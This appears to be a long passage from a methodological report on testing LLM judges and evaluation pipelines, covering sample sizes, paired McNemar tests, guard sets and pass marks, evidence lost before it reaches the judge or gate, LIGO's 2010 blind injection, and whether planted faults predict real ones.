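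The number of outputs needed grows quickly as the decline gets smaller. Detecting a rise in prevalence from 2% to 3% with the shop's judge takes about 17,900 outputs per version. With 500 per version, prevalence would have to rise from 2% to nearly 9% for the team to have an 80% chance of noticing.

A team that wants to show that the fault rate is below a limit also has to convert the limit into a flag rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Noisy but Valid* with the same formula, so a limit of 4% faulty answers becomes a flag rate of 8% for the shop's judge. They also show that uncertainty in *s* and *a* can reduce power so much that, with a poor judge, the team would do better to ignore the verdicts and use the human labels alone.

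An update that changes the judge's error rates can hide a real decline or make one appear where there is none. If the new version writes in a style that the judge wrongly flags more often, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%, the flag rate reaches about 9.5% with no increase in faults. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a worked example with four groups of equal quality. An analysis of the judge's raw scores found a false difference every time, while an analysis corrected with 30 human ratings per group found one in 15 of 300 repetitions.

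The opposite error is worse for a safety check. If the update adds a kind of fault that the judge flags no more often than it flags sound answers, the flag rate stays at 6.5% while the prevalence triples. Before calculating a sample size, the team therefore has to check that the judge can catch the fault at all.

### When both versions answer the same prompts

The team can detect a given decline with fewer outputs by giving both versions the same customer questions. The judge tends to flag answers to some questions whichever version wrote them, and comparing the two answers to each question removes much of this variation.

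Suppose both versions answer the same 600 questions. The judge flags 39 of the old answers and 57 of the new ones, including 27 questions on which it flags both. It therefore flags only the old answer on 12 questions and only the new answer on 30. If the update made no difference, the judge would be equally likely to flag either answer on each of these 42 questions, and the chance that it would flag the new one on at least 30 is 0.4%. Comparing 39 flags with 57 as if the questions had been different gives 2.8%, which is much weaker evidence.

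This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. They used benchmarks with automatic scoring, so their results don't include the errors of a judge. With enough questions, the test could attribute an accuracy drop of only 0.3 percentage points to a real decline. The number of changed verdicts matters because the approximate number of questions needed is

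*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *c* is the share of questions on which the verdict changes and *d* is the difference between the two flag rates. With *d* at three points, the shop needs about 600 questions if 7% of verdicts change. If the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, nearly 15% would change and the requirement would return to 1,280. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired design needed fewer questions every time, with a median reduction by a factor of 2.15.

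Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change, because they make the test longer without adding evidence. This let them cut one benchmark almost in half. Dropping questions is riskier for a team that fears an unfamiliar regression, since the model may get a question wrong after the next update even if it has always answered it correctly before.

### How many guards are enough

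Sample size matters for guards as well. If the judge catches all of 30 independent guards, its miss rate on cases of this kind could still be as high as about 10%, by the zero-event bound. The bound falls to 5% if the judge catches all of 60, and to 1% if it catches all of 300. If the 30 guards include five cases of each of six fault types, the judge could still be missing up to 45% of any one type.

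Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If the team made its 30 guards by writing five versions of each of six faulty answers, a judge that catches one version will probably catch the other four. In the extreme case where all five versions of an answer always get the same verdict, the team has only six independent tests, and the bound rises from about 10% to 39%.

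Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, report a real example. They had agents look up values in the datasheets of electronic components, and built a detector for runs in which the agent gave the right value without properly consulting the document. The detector flagged none of 207 sound runs. However, the runs came from only 25 claims about the components, which three models had looked up several times. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one trial:

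| Unit counted | Number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 207 | 1.4% |
| Combination of claim and model | 74 | 4.0% |
| Claim | 25 | about 11% |

A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per claim and *r* is the correlation between results for the same claim. With about eight runs per claim and a correlation of 0.5, the 207 runs would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones. But Ye and Lin could not estimate the correlation, because every result was the same. When there are no events, it is therefore safer to base the bound on the number of distinct claims.

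Clustering can also make a difference between two evaluators look more certain than it is. In the study of AI code review, Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran each of four review pipelines three times per file. One pipeline found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent, gave a *p*-value of 0.017 for this difference. It gave 0.019 for another comparison, 18 of 24 against 9 of 24, and both results would normally count as significant.

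The three runs on a file mostly gave the same result. Of the 32 combinations of file and pipeline, 21 had either no successes or three. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. In the first comparison, the pipelines tied on three files, and the same pipeline did better on the other five. If neither pipeline were better overall, each of those five files would be equally likely to favor either one, giving 32 equally likely patterns. In only two of these does the same pipeline do better on all five files, so the *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The *p*-value for the second comparison rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

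The pipelines may well differ, but eight files are too few to tell, and more runs on the same files would not have solved this. Under Kwon's test, the result is significant only if at least six files favour the same pipeline and none favours the other. Kwon estimates that a follow-up needs 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the true difference.

Even a very large test can be too small to detect the gaps between models. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala checked whether that was enough to detect, with 80% power, gaps as large as the nine between neighbouring models in its top ten. The test was too small for four of the nine if the questions were independent, and for six once Kotawala allowed for similar results within a subject.

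### Repeated runs of an unstable judge

Some judges change their verdict when they read the same output again. Ghafouri reran a tenth of the judgments and got the same verdict 93.4% of the time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as a typical rate of change for Claude and Gemini judges. If the shop's team edits its judge's prompt and sees 5% of the verdicts change, the edit may have had no effect. The team would need about 185 items to distinguish a 10% rate of change from the usual 5%, and 477 to distinguish an 8% rate.

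Whether extra runs help depends on what the team wants to know. If it runs *k* guards *m* times each, the variance of the average catch rate is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

where *B* measures how much the guards differ in difficulty and *W* how much the verdict on one guard varies between runs. More runs reduce only the second term. They help the team find out whether the judge has changed on these particular guards, because the guards' difficulty is the same before and after. They help much less in estimating how the judge would do on other faults, which requires more guards.

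The team should record how often the judge flags each guard, and avoid reducing the runs to a majority vote unless it also uses one in production. If a judge flags a fault in 60% of runs, a majority vote of nine runs will flag it 73% of the time, but a single production run will still miss it 40% of the time. Voting also can't remove errors that all the runs share. When Ghafouri combined six judges, paired discrimination rose only from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes.

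### Setting the pass mark

A tempting rule is that the judge must catch every guard. But a judge that catches 95% of such faults has only a 21% chance of catching 30 out of 30. The team would keep repairing a judge that had not changed, or would start ignoring the test. A better mark weighs the risk of failing a good judge against that of passing a bad one. Suppose a catch rate of 95% is acceptable and 80% is not:

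| Misses allowed in 30 guards | Chance that the 95% judge passes | Chance that the 80% judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 1% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 94% | 12% |

With 30 guards, no pass mark keeps the risk of failing the good judge and the risk of passing the bad one both below 5%. With 60 guards and six misses allowed, the good judge passes 97% of the time and the bad one 3%. These figures apply to independent guards, so a set made from a few originals has to be larger.

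With a single pass mark for the whole set, the judge could pass while missing the worst faults. In Ghafouri's study, MedGemma 27B caught 78% of all planted errors but missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The team can require the judge to catch a short list of severe faults every time and apply a lower pass mark to the rest. The clean twins need a separate limit.

The team should write down the marks, the number of runs and the treatment of related cases before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to justify a mark that the judge happens to meet. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their prompts, treats changes below 0.02 on its scale as unimportant, but discloses that this threshold was set after the first judge's results. An earlier version of the study tested three judges and reported no effect on factuality tasks, whereas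 in the larger study only four of 24 judges stayed within the threshold on those tasks.

Kwon fixed most of the rules in advance and saved dated copies to prove it. For one pipeline, the last copy dates from four minutes after scoring began, so Kwon doesn't claim that those rules came first. Kwon also added the correction for clustering later, and therefore published the original and corrected *p*-values side by side.

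## From the fault to the alarm

A judge can meet its pass mark on every set of guards while a faulty update still gets through, because the judge is only one part of the path from a fault to an alarm. The table follows 1,000 faulty answers from the shop's assistant along this path, with invented rates:

| Step | How it can fail | Share that gets through | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault reaches the judge's input | The logging software drops the refund policy | 90% | 900 |
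| The judge notices it | The judge reads "45 days" and lets it pass | 90% | 810 |
| The scoring scheme can record it | The form has scores only for tone and helpfulness | 80% | 648 |
| The gate acts on the record | The gate runs before the last results arrive | 95% | 616 |

Each rate applies to the faults that remain after the previous steps, so about 62% of faults (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) count towards an alarm. A perfect judge would raise this only to 68%, while a scoring form with room for every fault would raise it to 77%.

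The team sends the guards described so far straight to the judge with the policy attached, so the guards test the second step. They also test the third if the team reads the stored score instead of the judge's explanation. The shop's guards would therefore show a catch rate of 90% or 72%, and neither figure would change if the production software stopped sending the judge the refund policy.

The judge also tends to miss particular kinds of fault. Without the policy, it may miss nearly every wrong refund period and still catch every rude reply, so an average detection rate of 62% can hide a rate near zero for the fault that matters most.

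### What the judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges with and without the material an answer was supposed to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

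In LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark, people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document, although prices differed at least tenfold. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people have marked the errors, the most capable judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge had 0.336 with it.

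A newer model may do better without the source when its training data happens to include the facts, but it is unlikely to get the shop's current refund policy right unless somebody supplies the text.

Kumar and colleagues also varied what they supplied:

| Change to the judge's input | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a correct reference summary beside the news article | The judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article |
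| Replace the source with a plausible but wrong document | False complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 |
| Bury the source among ten irrelevant documents | Recall fell by 2 to 5 percentage points |
| Keep only the most relevant 11% of the source | The judge kept 98% of its recall |
| Number the source's sentences and require a citation for each complaint | False complaints per error-free answer fell from 3.36 to 2.88 |

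A reference answer did help on questions with only one correct answer. The shop's assistant can word a good reply in many ways, so its judge probably needs the relevant clauses of the current policy more than it needs a reference answer.

Some of the recall figures depend on how the study matched a judge's complaints to human-marked errors. On RAGTruth, with lenient matching, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors caught from 65% to 91%. With strict matching, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge got credit whenever it quoted the faulty text, even if its complaint was about something else. The balanced accuracy scores avoid this problem because they compare verdicts directly with labels. Kumar and colleagues also recorded 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Of those, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met their numerical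 targets, so the overall result is more reliable than the individual figures.

When a judge does badly, its score alone doesn't show whether the input or the judge is at fault. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CatchBench* about methods for auditing agents, where a thin record or a weak method can produce the same low score. The shop's team can find out which is at fault by running its guards twice, once with complete inputs assembled by hand and once with the inputs the production software prepares. If the judge catches 90% of the faults in the first run and 60% in the second, the software is losing evidence.

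### Testing the input without the judge

The blank steps mentioned at the start came from software of this kind. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* examines a pipeline in which a program called a renderer turned the record of an agent's run into text for the judge. The renderer copied the agent's messages but left out its tool calls, which the record kept in a separate field. Agents often act without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged came out blank.

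The pipeline's safeguards did not catch the missing tool calls. Two checking programs passed the files, and every file matched its hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. But the renderer had dropped the tool calls before anyone calculated the hashes, so a match showed only that the file had not changed since then.

The judges' verdicts did not reveal the problem either. Claude Opus 5 read each step twice and abstained at least once on every blank step. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 faulty blank steps and 22 of the 27 correct ones, so its high detection rate did not show that it could tell them apart. After the researchers restored the tool calls, Opus 5 went from flagging two of the 30 faulty steps to flagging 20, and from none of the 30 correct steps to two.

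The paper proposes four tests of the judge's input. None needs a working judge, because a small stand-in program can record exactly what the judge would receive.

1. Render a message that contains nothing but a tool call. The call's name and arguments should appear in the right place in the judge's text, and the correct label should not appear anywhere.
2. Break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checking program objects. Both checkers in this pipeline accepted a tool result that answered no call, because they looked for a result to every call but not for a call behind every result.
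3. Make a required check fail, then run the next stage anyway. Nothing from the failed run should reach the judge. In this pipeline, the stand-in received a file with a missing tool call.
4. Change a file after its last check. The judge should refuse it, but here the stand-in read the altered version.

The researchers then added three controls and tried 19 constructed faults. The controls stopped 18 before the stand-in read anything, and the last was a leftover script that never ran. Halting after a failed check was enough to stop 11. The researchers knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they studied this pipeline because they had already found the missing tool calls, so other pipelines may do worse.

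The judge can also receive the wrong evidence. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this on tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a scoring function compares the final database with the correct one. To work out the correct state, the function resets the database, carries out a reference solution and leaves the result there. This is harmless if the software scores each run once, but Chen's software scored the run separately after it had ended, when the database already held the result of the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

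As a result, 4,194 of 4,320 runs passed the database comparison. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. The correction lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and moved the leading agent to third of four. An agent that only said goodbye had also passed the comparison. Running such an agent would be an excellent check for this fault, but only if it went through the same software as the real runs, because the scoring function gives the right answer when called once on its own.

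### Suspicions that never reached the gate

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how a judge can detect a fault without raising an alarm. The agent in the study takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart and must get the customer's confirmation before placing the order. A program generated test conversations, most of them with five to nine customer messages.

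A judge read each conversation and gave a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also add a note about any bug it suspected. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. The gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of fixed rules, and did not read the judge's scores or notes.

To set a reference, people read the full conversations and the tool calls, and counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In the first batch they found nine patterns, and the automated system had caught two of them. In the second batch, mentioned earlier, the gate caught none of the 23 defects. The 95% intervals for the share caught are wide, at 6% to 55% for the patterns and 0% to 14% for the defects. A third batch produced 147 suspected issues, and 85 of them survived a second reading that tried to refute them. Several of the patterns in this batch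 were old faults that had returned after a fix, and the gate missed these regressions too.

The judge recorded much more than the gate reported. It noted a suspicion about 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate failed none of them. A keyword search suggests that 114 of these notes were about the cart or the confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer who had just remembered a dairy allergy told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent failed to check the cart against the allergy first, and the judge filed this under brand voice too. Of the 30 patterns people found across the study, 15 concerned state-tracking, guardrails, recovery or safety, and the form had no category for any of these.

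A team that tested this judge with a faulty order would get a different result depending on where it looked. The judge's note might describe the fault correctly, but the scores would show poor brand voice and the gate would show a pass.

However, connecting the notes to the gate might block many good conversations. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 125 suspicions were correct. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common, so at least one of them found defects in 16, or 20%. The judge recorded suspicions about 57% of the conversations in its set. If the two sets are similar, many of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them would block more than half of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and letting them trip the gate,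 but have not tested this.

The catch rates also have several weaknesses, acknowledged in the study. The computer-generated conversations were weighted towards difficult requests, such as cancellations and complicated dietary needs, so the system might catch a larger share of the faults that real customers meet. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and the two people who labelled the sample each missed some that the other found. The batches count different things, so pooling them makes no sense.

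None of this affects the finding that the gate ignored the judge, because that finding follows from the code. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned nothing. It passed all 144 in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note.

A gate that acts on the judge's report can still make the model's answers worse. Some systems send the report back to the model and ask for a new version. Kumar and colleagues tried this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can check. The original answers met 84% of the constraints. Answers that the model revised using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions met 70%, while answers it revised without a report met 87%.

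### Checks that remove themselves

A fault can also prevent the check for it from running. Chen wrote 21 defective versions of tau-bench's scoring function to see whether a set of eight checks would find the defects. One check makes the function fail partway through, then tests whether it restores the database and reports the error. Chen tried each version in two areas of tau-bench and one artificial setting. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the defective function behaved measurably differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of these.

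The three misses were the same defect in each setting. The function suppressed its own error and carried on, so the check had no error to examine and recorded "not applicable". No other check raised an alarm. Chen had grouped the defects into seven classes, and the checks caught at least one defect in every class, so a summary by class would have shown seven out of seven. Because Chen wrote all the defects, the score of 54 out of 57 does not estimate how many unknown defects the checks would find.

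The shop could have the same problem with a rule that compares any return period in an answer with the policy. If an update makes the assistant leave the period out, the rule has nothing to compare and returns "not applicable" for the answers that got worse. If the software counts this as a pass, as Xu's live system did with skipped checks, the regression leaves the pass rate unchanged or improves it.

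The team can store a list of the checks that should apply to each guard, and treat an unexpected "not applicable" as a failure. It should also track how often each check applies to real answers. If the return-period rule applied to 40% of answers last week and 5% today, something has changed even though no check has failed.

### Running a fault through the production path

An end-to-end test puts the fault in at the start of the production path and looks for the alarm at the end. The shop's team could do it as follows:

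1. Record the planted answers, their labels and the time of the test somewhere the judge can't read.
2. Add the answers to the log from which the production software draws its samples, without sending them to customers.
3. Let the usual software select, prepare, judge and score them.
4. Check that the gate blocks the release and that the person responsible hears about it.
5. Remove the planted answers from the quality figures.

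One planted answer can't trip a gate that works on totals. If the gate blocks a release when more than 5% of 500 answers are flagged, at least 26 flags must reach it. With 60 planted answers in the sample and a chain that lets 62% through, about 37 would count, well above the threshold. The team should then repeat the test with the 60 clean twins, which should not trip the gate. If the gate fails to block the faulty batch, saved copies of the judge's input, explanation and score will show where the faults disappeared.

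A test that starts at the log skips everything that happens before the log is written. To include the logging, the team can run a damaged version of the assistant, such as one without the refund policy, in a test environment that uses the production logging, judge and gate.

### LIGO's false signal

Physicists ran this kind of test in 2010 on LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted in 1916, and by 2010 nobody had detected one directly. Years without a detection could mean that no strong enough wave had arrived, or that the instruments, software or people would have missed one.

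Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, an account by two LIGO scientists, describes a team of about five people who had permission to add false signals in secret. Everyone else knew only that false signals might be added. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, explain that the team moved the mirrors inside LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, to imitate a passing gravitational wave. Because the false signal of 16 September 2010 began in the instruments, it tested every later step.

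The software sent an alert soon after the signal arrived. Nine people on call discussed it for about half an hour, decided it looked valid and directed robotic telescopes towards its apparent source.

The analysts then estimated how often noise alone would produce such a strong signal in both LIGO detectors. They shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, so that a real wave could no longer line up, and counted the coincidences that remained. With 100 shifts, they could say only that the false-alarm rate was below one in 23 years. Trying every possible five-second shift on four months of data gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise, with five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, or one in 40,000 years. They had searched six categories of event, so they multiplied the rate by six to get about one in 7,000 years.

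All five coincidences paired the false signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out the seconds around the signal, they found no coincidences, so the estimate depended on whether they counted the candidate as part of its own background. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, discusses this as one of several difficult issues the exercise raised.

After six months, the scientists had written a paper announcing the discovery, an internal committee had checked it, and the collaboration had voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, LIGO's director opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* reports that the exercise also exposed two errors in the injection software, one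 that made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes and another that put the source in the wrong part of the sky. The analysts had measured the signal correctly, but because of these errors their results at first disagreed with the label.

In an earlier injection, the search software found the signal, but a data-quality rule later rejected it because earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one of the sites. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that, on closer examination, the shaking did little to weaken the evidence. A test of the search software alone would have counted this injection as a success.

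LIGO also lost track of a false signal. *GW070605* (2026) describes how a new analysis of old data found what looked like an unknown event but turned out to be an undocumented injection. The original searches missed it because they required a signal in at least two detectors, and nobody could have counted it as a miss without a record of the injection.

The 2010 exercise took hundreds of people and a lot of time, and it tested one strong signal of a kind the software was looking for. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. LIGO also tests its searches with many simulated signals, some of which it adds directly to the data.

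On 14 September 2015, LIGO's upgraded detectors picked up a real gravitational wave. The scientists first had to rule out another injection, which meant examining dozens of data channels. They then started from the detection checklist they had used in 2010.

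## Do constructed failures predict real ones?

Like LIGO's scientists, a team that tests its judge on constructed failures learns how well the judge detects what somebody chose to plant. The team wants to know what share of faults the judge will catch after the next update, and that share may be much lower.

There are three possible causes of a gap. The constructed faults may be too easy, they may come in the wrong proportions, or the real failures may include a kind that nobody imagined. Suppose the shop's team could see all the relevant rates:

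| Fault | Share of guards | Guards caught | Share of real faults | Real faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund terms | 80% | 95% | 30% | 80% |
| Missing condition | 20% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Mixes up two orders by the same customer | none | – | 20% | 10% |

The judge catches 88% of the guards. Missing conditions are much more common in real answers than among the guards, and weighting the two guard results by each fault's share in real answers lowers the figure to 73%. Real examples of both faults are also harder to spot than the constructed ones, which lowers it to 58%. Including the mixed-up orders, which no guard covers, lowers it further to 48.5%.

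The team can correct the proportions by arithmetic once it has counted its real faults by type, but it needs harder cases to correct the difficulty. It cannot correct for a fault that nobody imagined, because the guard has no result for that fault.

### Mutants and real bugs

Software testers have argued since the 1970s about whether constructed failures predict real ones. Mutation testing measures a test suite by the share of mutants it detects, where each mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate bug. Real bugs are often larger and stranger. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons to expect the method to work anyway. The first was the assumption that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so most bugs are small. The second was the assumption that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple errors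 in a program will also detect most of the complex ones. They called this the coupling effect and offered it as an empirical principle, not a theorem.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* For each of 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, they compared a test suite that missed the bug with the same suite plus a test that exposed it. They counted the bug as coupled to any mutants that the added test detected and the original suite missed.

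By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to ordinary mutants. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17%, which included wrong algorithms, did not correspond to any mutant. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even when they ran the same amount of code.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) pointed out that mutation scores can correlate with real bug detection simply because larger test suites detect more of both mutants and real bugs. When they compared suites of the same size, using real bugs from large C and Java programs, they found only weak correlations. The suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen suites of equal size, so mutants were a good guide for improving a test suite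 even though they were a poor basis for predicting how many real bugs it would find.

How readily a judge flags runs is the counterpart of suite size. The small model in Mohammadi's study that flagged 397 of 400 runs would catch nearly all failures, constructed or real. In a study of many judges, a few like this would produce a strong correlation between the two catch rates, even if neither rate reflected an ability to recognise faults. Such a study would have to compare judges with similar false-alarm rates.

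The coupling effect may also be weaker for judges than for tests. A complicated bug usually changes some value in the program, and a sensitive test may check that value. A judge that spots one altered number in a good answer may still approve an answer that is wrong throughout but fluent and consistent, because no part of it stands out.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have measured how overly clear-cut test cases affect a diagnostic test's measured accuracy. Suppose a laboratory tries a new blood test on patients with advanced cancer and on healthy volunteers, and the test separates the two groups well. But in a clinic, doctors will use it on people with early tumours, which are harder to detect, and on people with similar symptoms from another cause, who are more likely to test positive by mistake. The resulting difference in accuracy is called spectrum bias.

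A set of constructed failures and clean twins can lack borderline answers, because the failures contain an obvious fault and the twins are answers that a reviewer has already approved. The set can therefore understate how often the judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, using 184 studies of 218 tests. They summarised each test's accuracy by its diagnostic odds ratio. With sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *a*, this is

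[*s*/(1 − *s*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

A higher ratio means the test better separates the sick from the healthy. Ratios were three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared known cases with healthy controls as in studies of ordinary patients.

A judge that catches 90% of constructed failures and flags 2.5% of clean twins has an odds ratio of 351. If that ratio were three times smaller on real faults, it would be 117, and the judge would catch 75% of them at the same false-alarm rate. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the factor for judges is anywhere near three.

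The medical estimate is uncertain. In *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls again gave the highest estimates, with ratios 4.9 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with no bias. Both analyses also compared different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

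### Rankings based on damaged texts

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* tests directly whether constructed faults can replace human ratings. The evaluators in this study are automatic metrics such as BLEU and COMET, most of which score a text by comparing it with a reference. A language model produced versions of each reference at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. The researchers then did the following:

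1. For each of 28 metric configurations, they calculated how well its scores tracked the level of damage.
2. They calculated how well the same configuration's scores tracked human ratings of real outputs.
3. They computed the rank correlation between the two lists of results, which they call the meta-correlation. A value of 1 means that both methods rank the metrics in the same order.

They repeated this with three models doing the damage, each with and without worked examples in its prompt. The table shows the lowest and highest of the six results:

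| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech and Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Summarising news | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translating from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translating between four other language pairs | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The damaged texts worked well for questions in Czech and Slovak but poorly for most translation. The good result for Czech to Ukrainian translation is partly an artefact of ROUGE, one of the metrics, whose standard version discards Cyrillic letters and so fails on Ukrainian text. Both methods ranked ROUGE near the bottom, which increased their agreement.

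The result could also depend heavily on which model produced the constructed failures. For news summaries, the meta-correlation was 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B, both with worked examples. A team without human ratings could not tell which of the two sets to trust. Rewording the instructions mattered much less, but the researchers checked this only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well.

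Even when damaged texts rank metrics nearly perfectly, they are a poor guide to how well a given metric will do on real outputs. On the Czech questions, one set of damaged texts reached a meta-correlation of 0.956. In that test, one version of BLEU correlated at 0.34 with human ratings but only 0.03 with the level of damage, and one version of COMET correlated at 0.54 and 0.27. For translation into Hausa, the correlation with damage could be the higher of the two. The same version of COMET correlated at 0.27 with human ratings and at 0.46 with the level of damage in one set of texts.

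The study didn't test language models as judges, and it measured correlations, not catch rates. If its pattern carries over, the shop's team could use constructed failures to choose between two candidate judges for some tasks, but couldn't use the winner's score to predict how many real faults it will catch.

### Planted and natural errors under the same judge

Few studies test the same judge on both constructed and natural errors. *EngTrace* does, although this was not its main purpose. Five language models each solved 60 engineering problems, and three experts labelled every step of the 300 solutions.

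The researchers wanted to know whether judges could find mistakes hidden behind a correct final answer. Experts had found 178 incorrect steps of this kind, but 175 were calculation errors. Conceptual errors were too rare to test, so the researchers planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. In 60 they changed a digit in an intermediate result, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule or formula without changing any numbers. Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. A catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original.

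| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught | Original steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

In another part of the study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged steps from the real solutions. Excluding solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, by far the oldest and smallest of the five models, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps. These results may not support the conclusion that GPT-5 catches 72% of planted slips and at most 10% of natural ones.

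The two figures are not comparable because the incorrect steps that reached the judges in this part of the study were an unusual selection. A program first matched each solution against the reference solution. It passed on only the steps it could not match, and only from correct answers with few matching steps and a random fifth of the wrong answers.

The results for MiMo-V2.5-Pro allow a fairer comparison, because it judged the natural errors with the same prompt as the planted ones. A program first recomputed the arithmetic, and MiMo read only the steps the program had not flagged. The program found 57 of the 178 incorrect steps behind correct answers, and MiMo found seven of the remaining 121, for a combined 36%. MiMo therefore caught about 6% of the natural errors it saw, compared with 72% of the changed digits.

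This comparison is still unfair to MiMo, because the program had already removed the slips that were easiest to verify. But even if MiMo had caught all 57 of those, its total would be 64 of 178 (36%), half its rate on the changed digits. Reading a whole solution instead of a single step doesn't seem to explain the gap either. MiMo caught 19 of 60 misstated rules when it read every unflagged step, about the same share as when it read one step at a time.

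The mix of the two defect types doesn't explain the forecast's error. MiMo catches about 52% of planted defects when the two types are weighted equally. Weighting them by their natural frequency, 175 slips to three other errors, raises the rate to 71% and makes the forecast worse.

A likelier explanation is that the natural slips were smaller. The final version of the arithmetic program found 76 of the 178 errors when it required exact rounding, but only 19 when it tolerated a deviation of 0.1%. For example, one slip gave 0.95300 where the correct value is 0.95263. All 178 errors also left the final answer correct, so they were the least damaging. MiMo may have detected some of them and treated them as harmless. Across all 300 solutions, including those with wrong answers, MiMo and the program together found 60% of the incorrect steps, so the judge did not miss natural errors in general.

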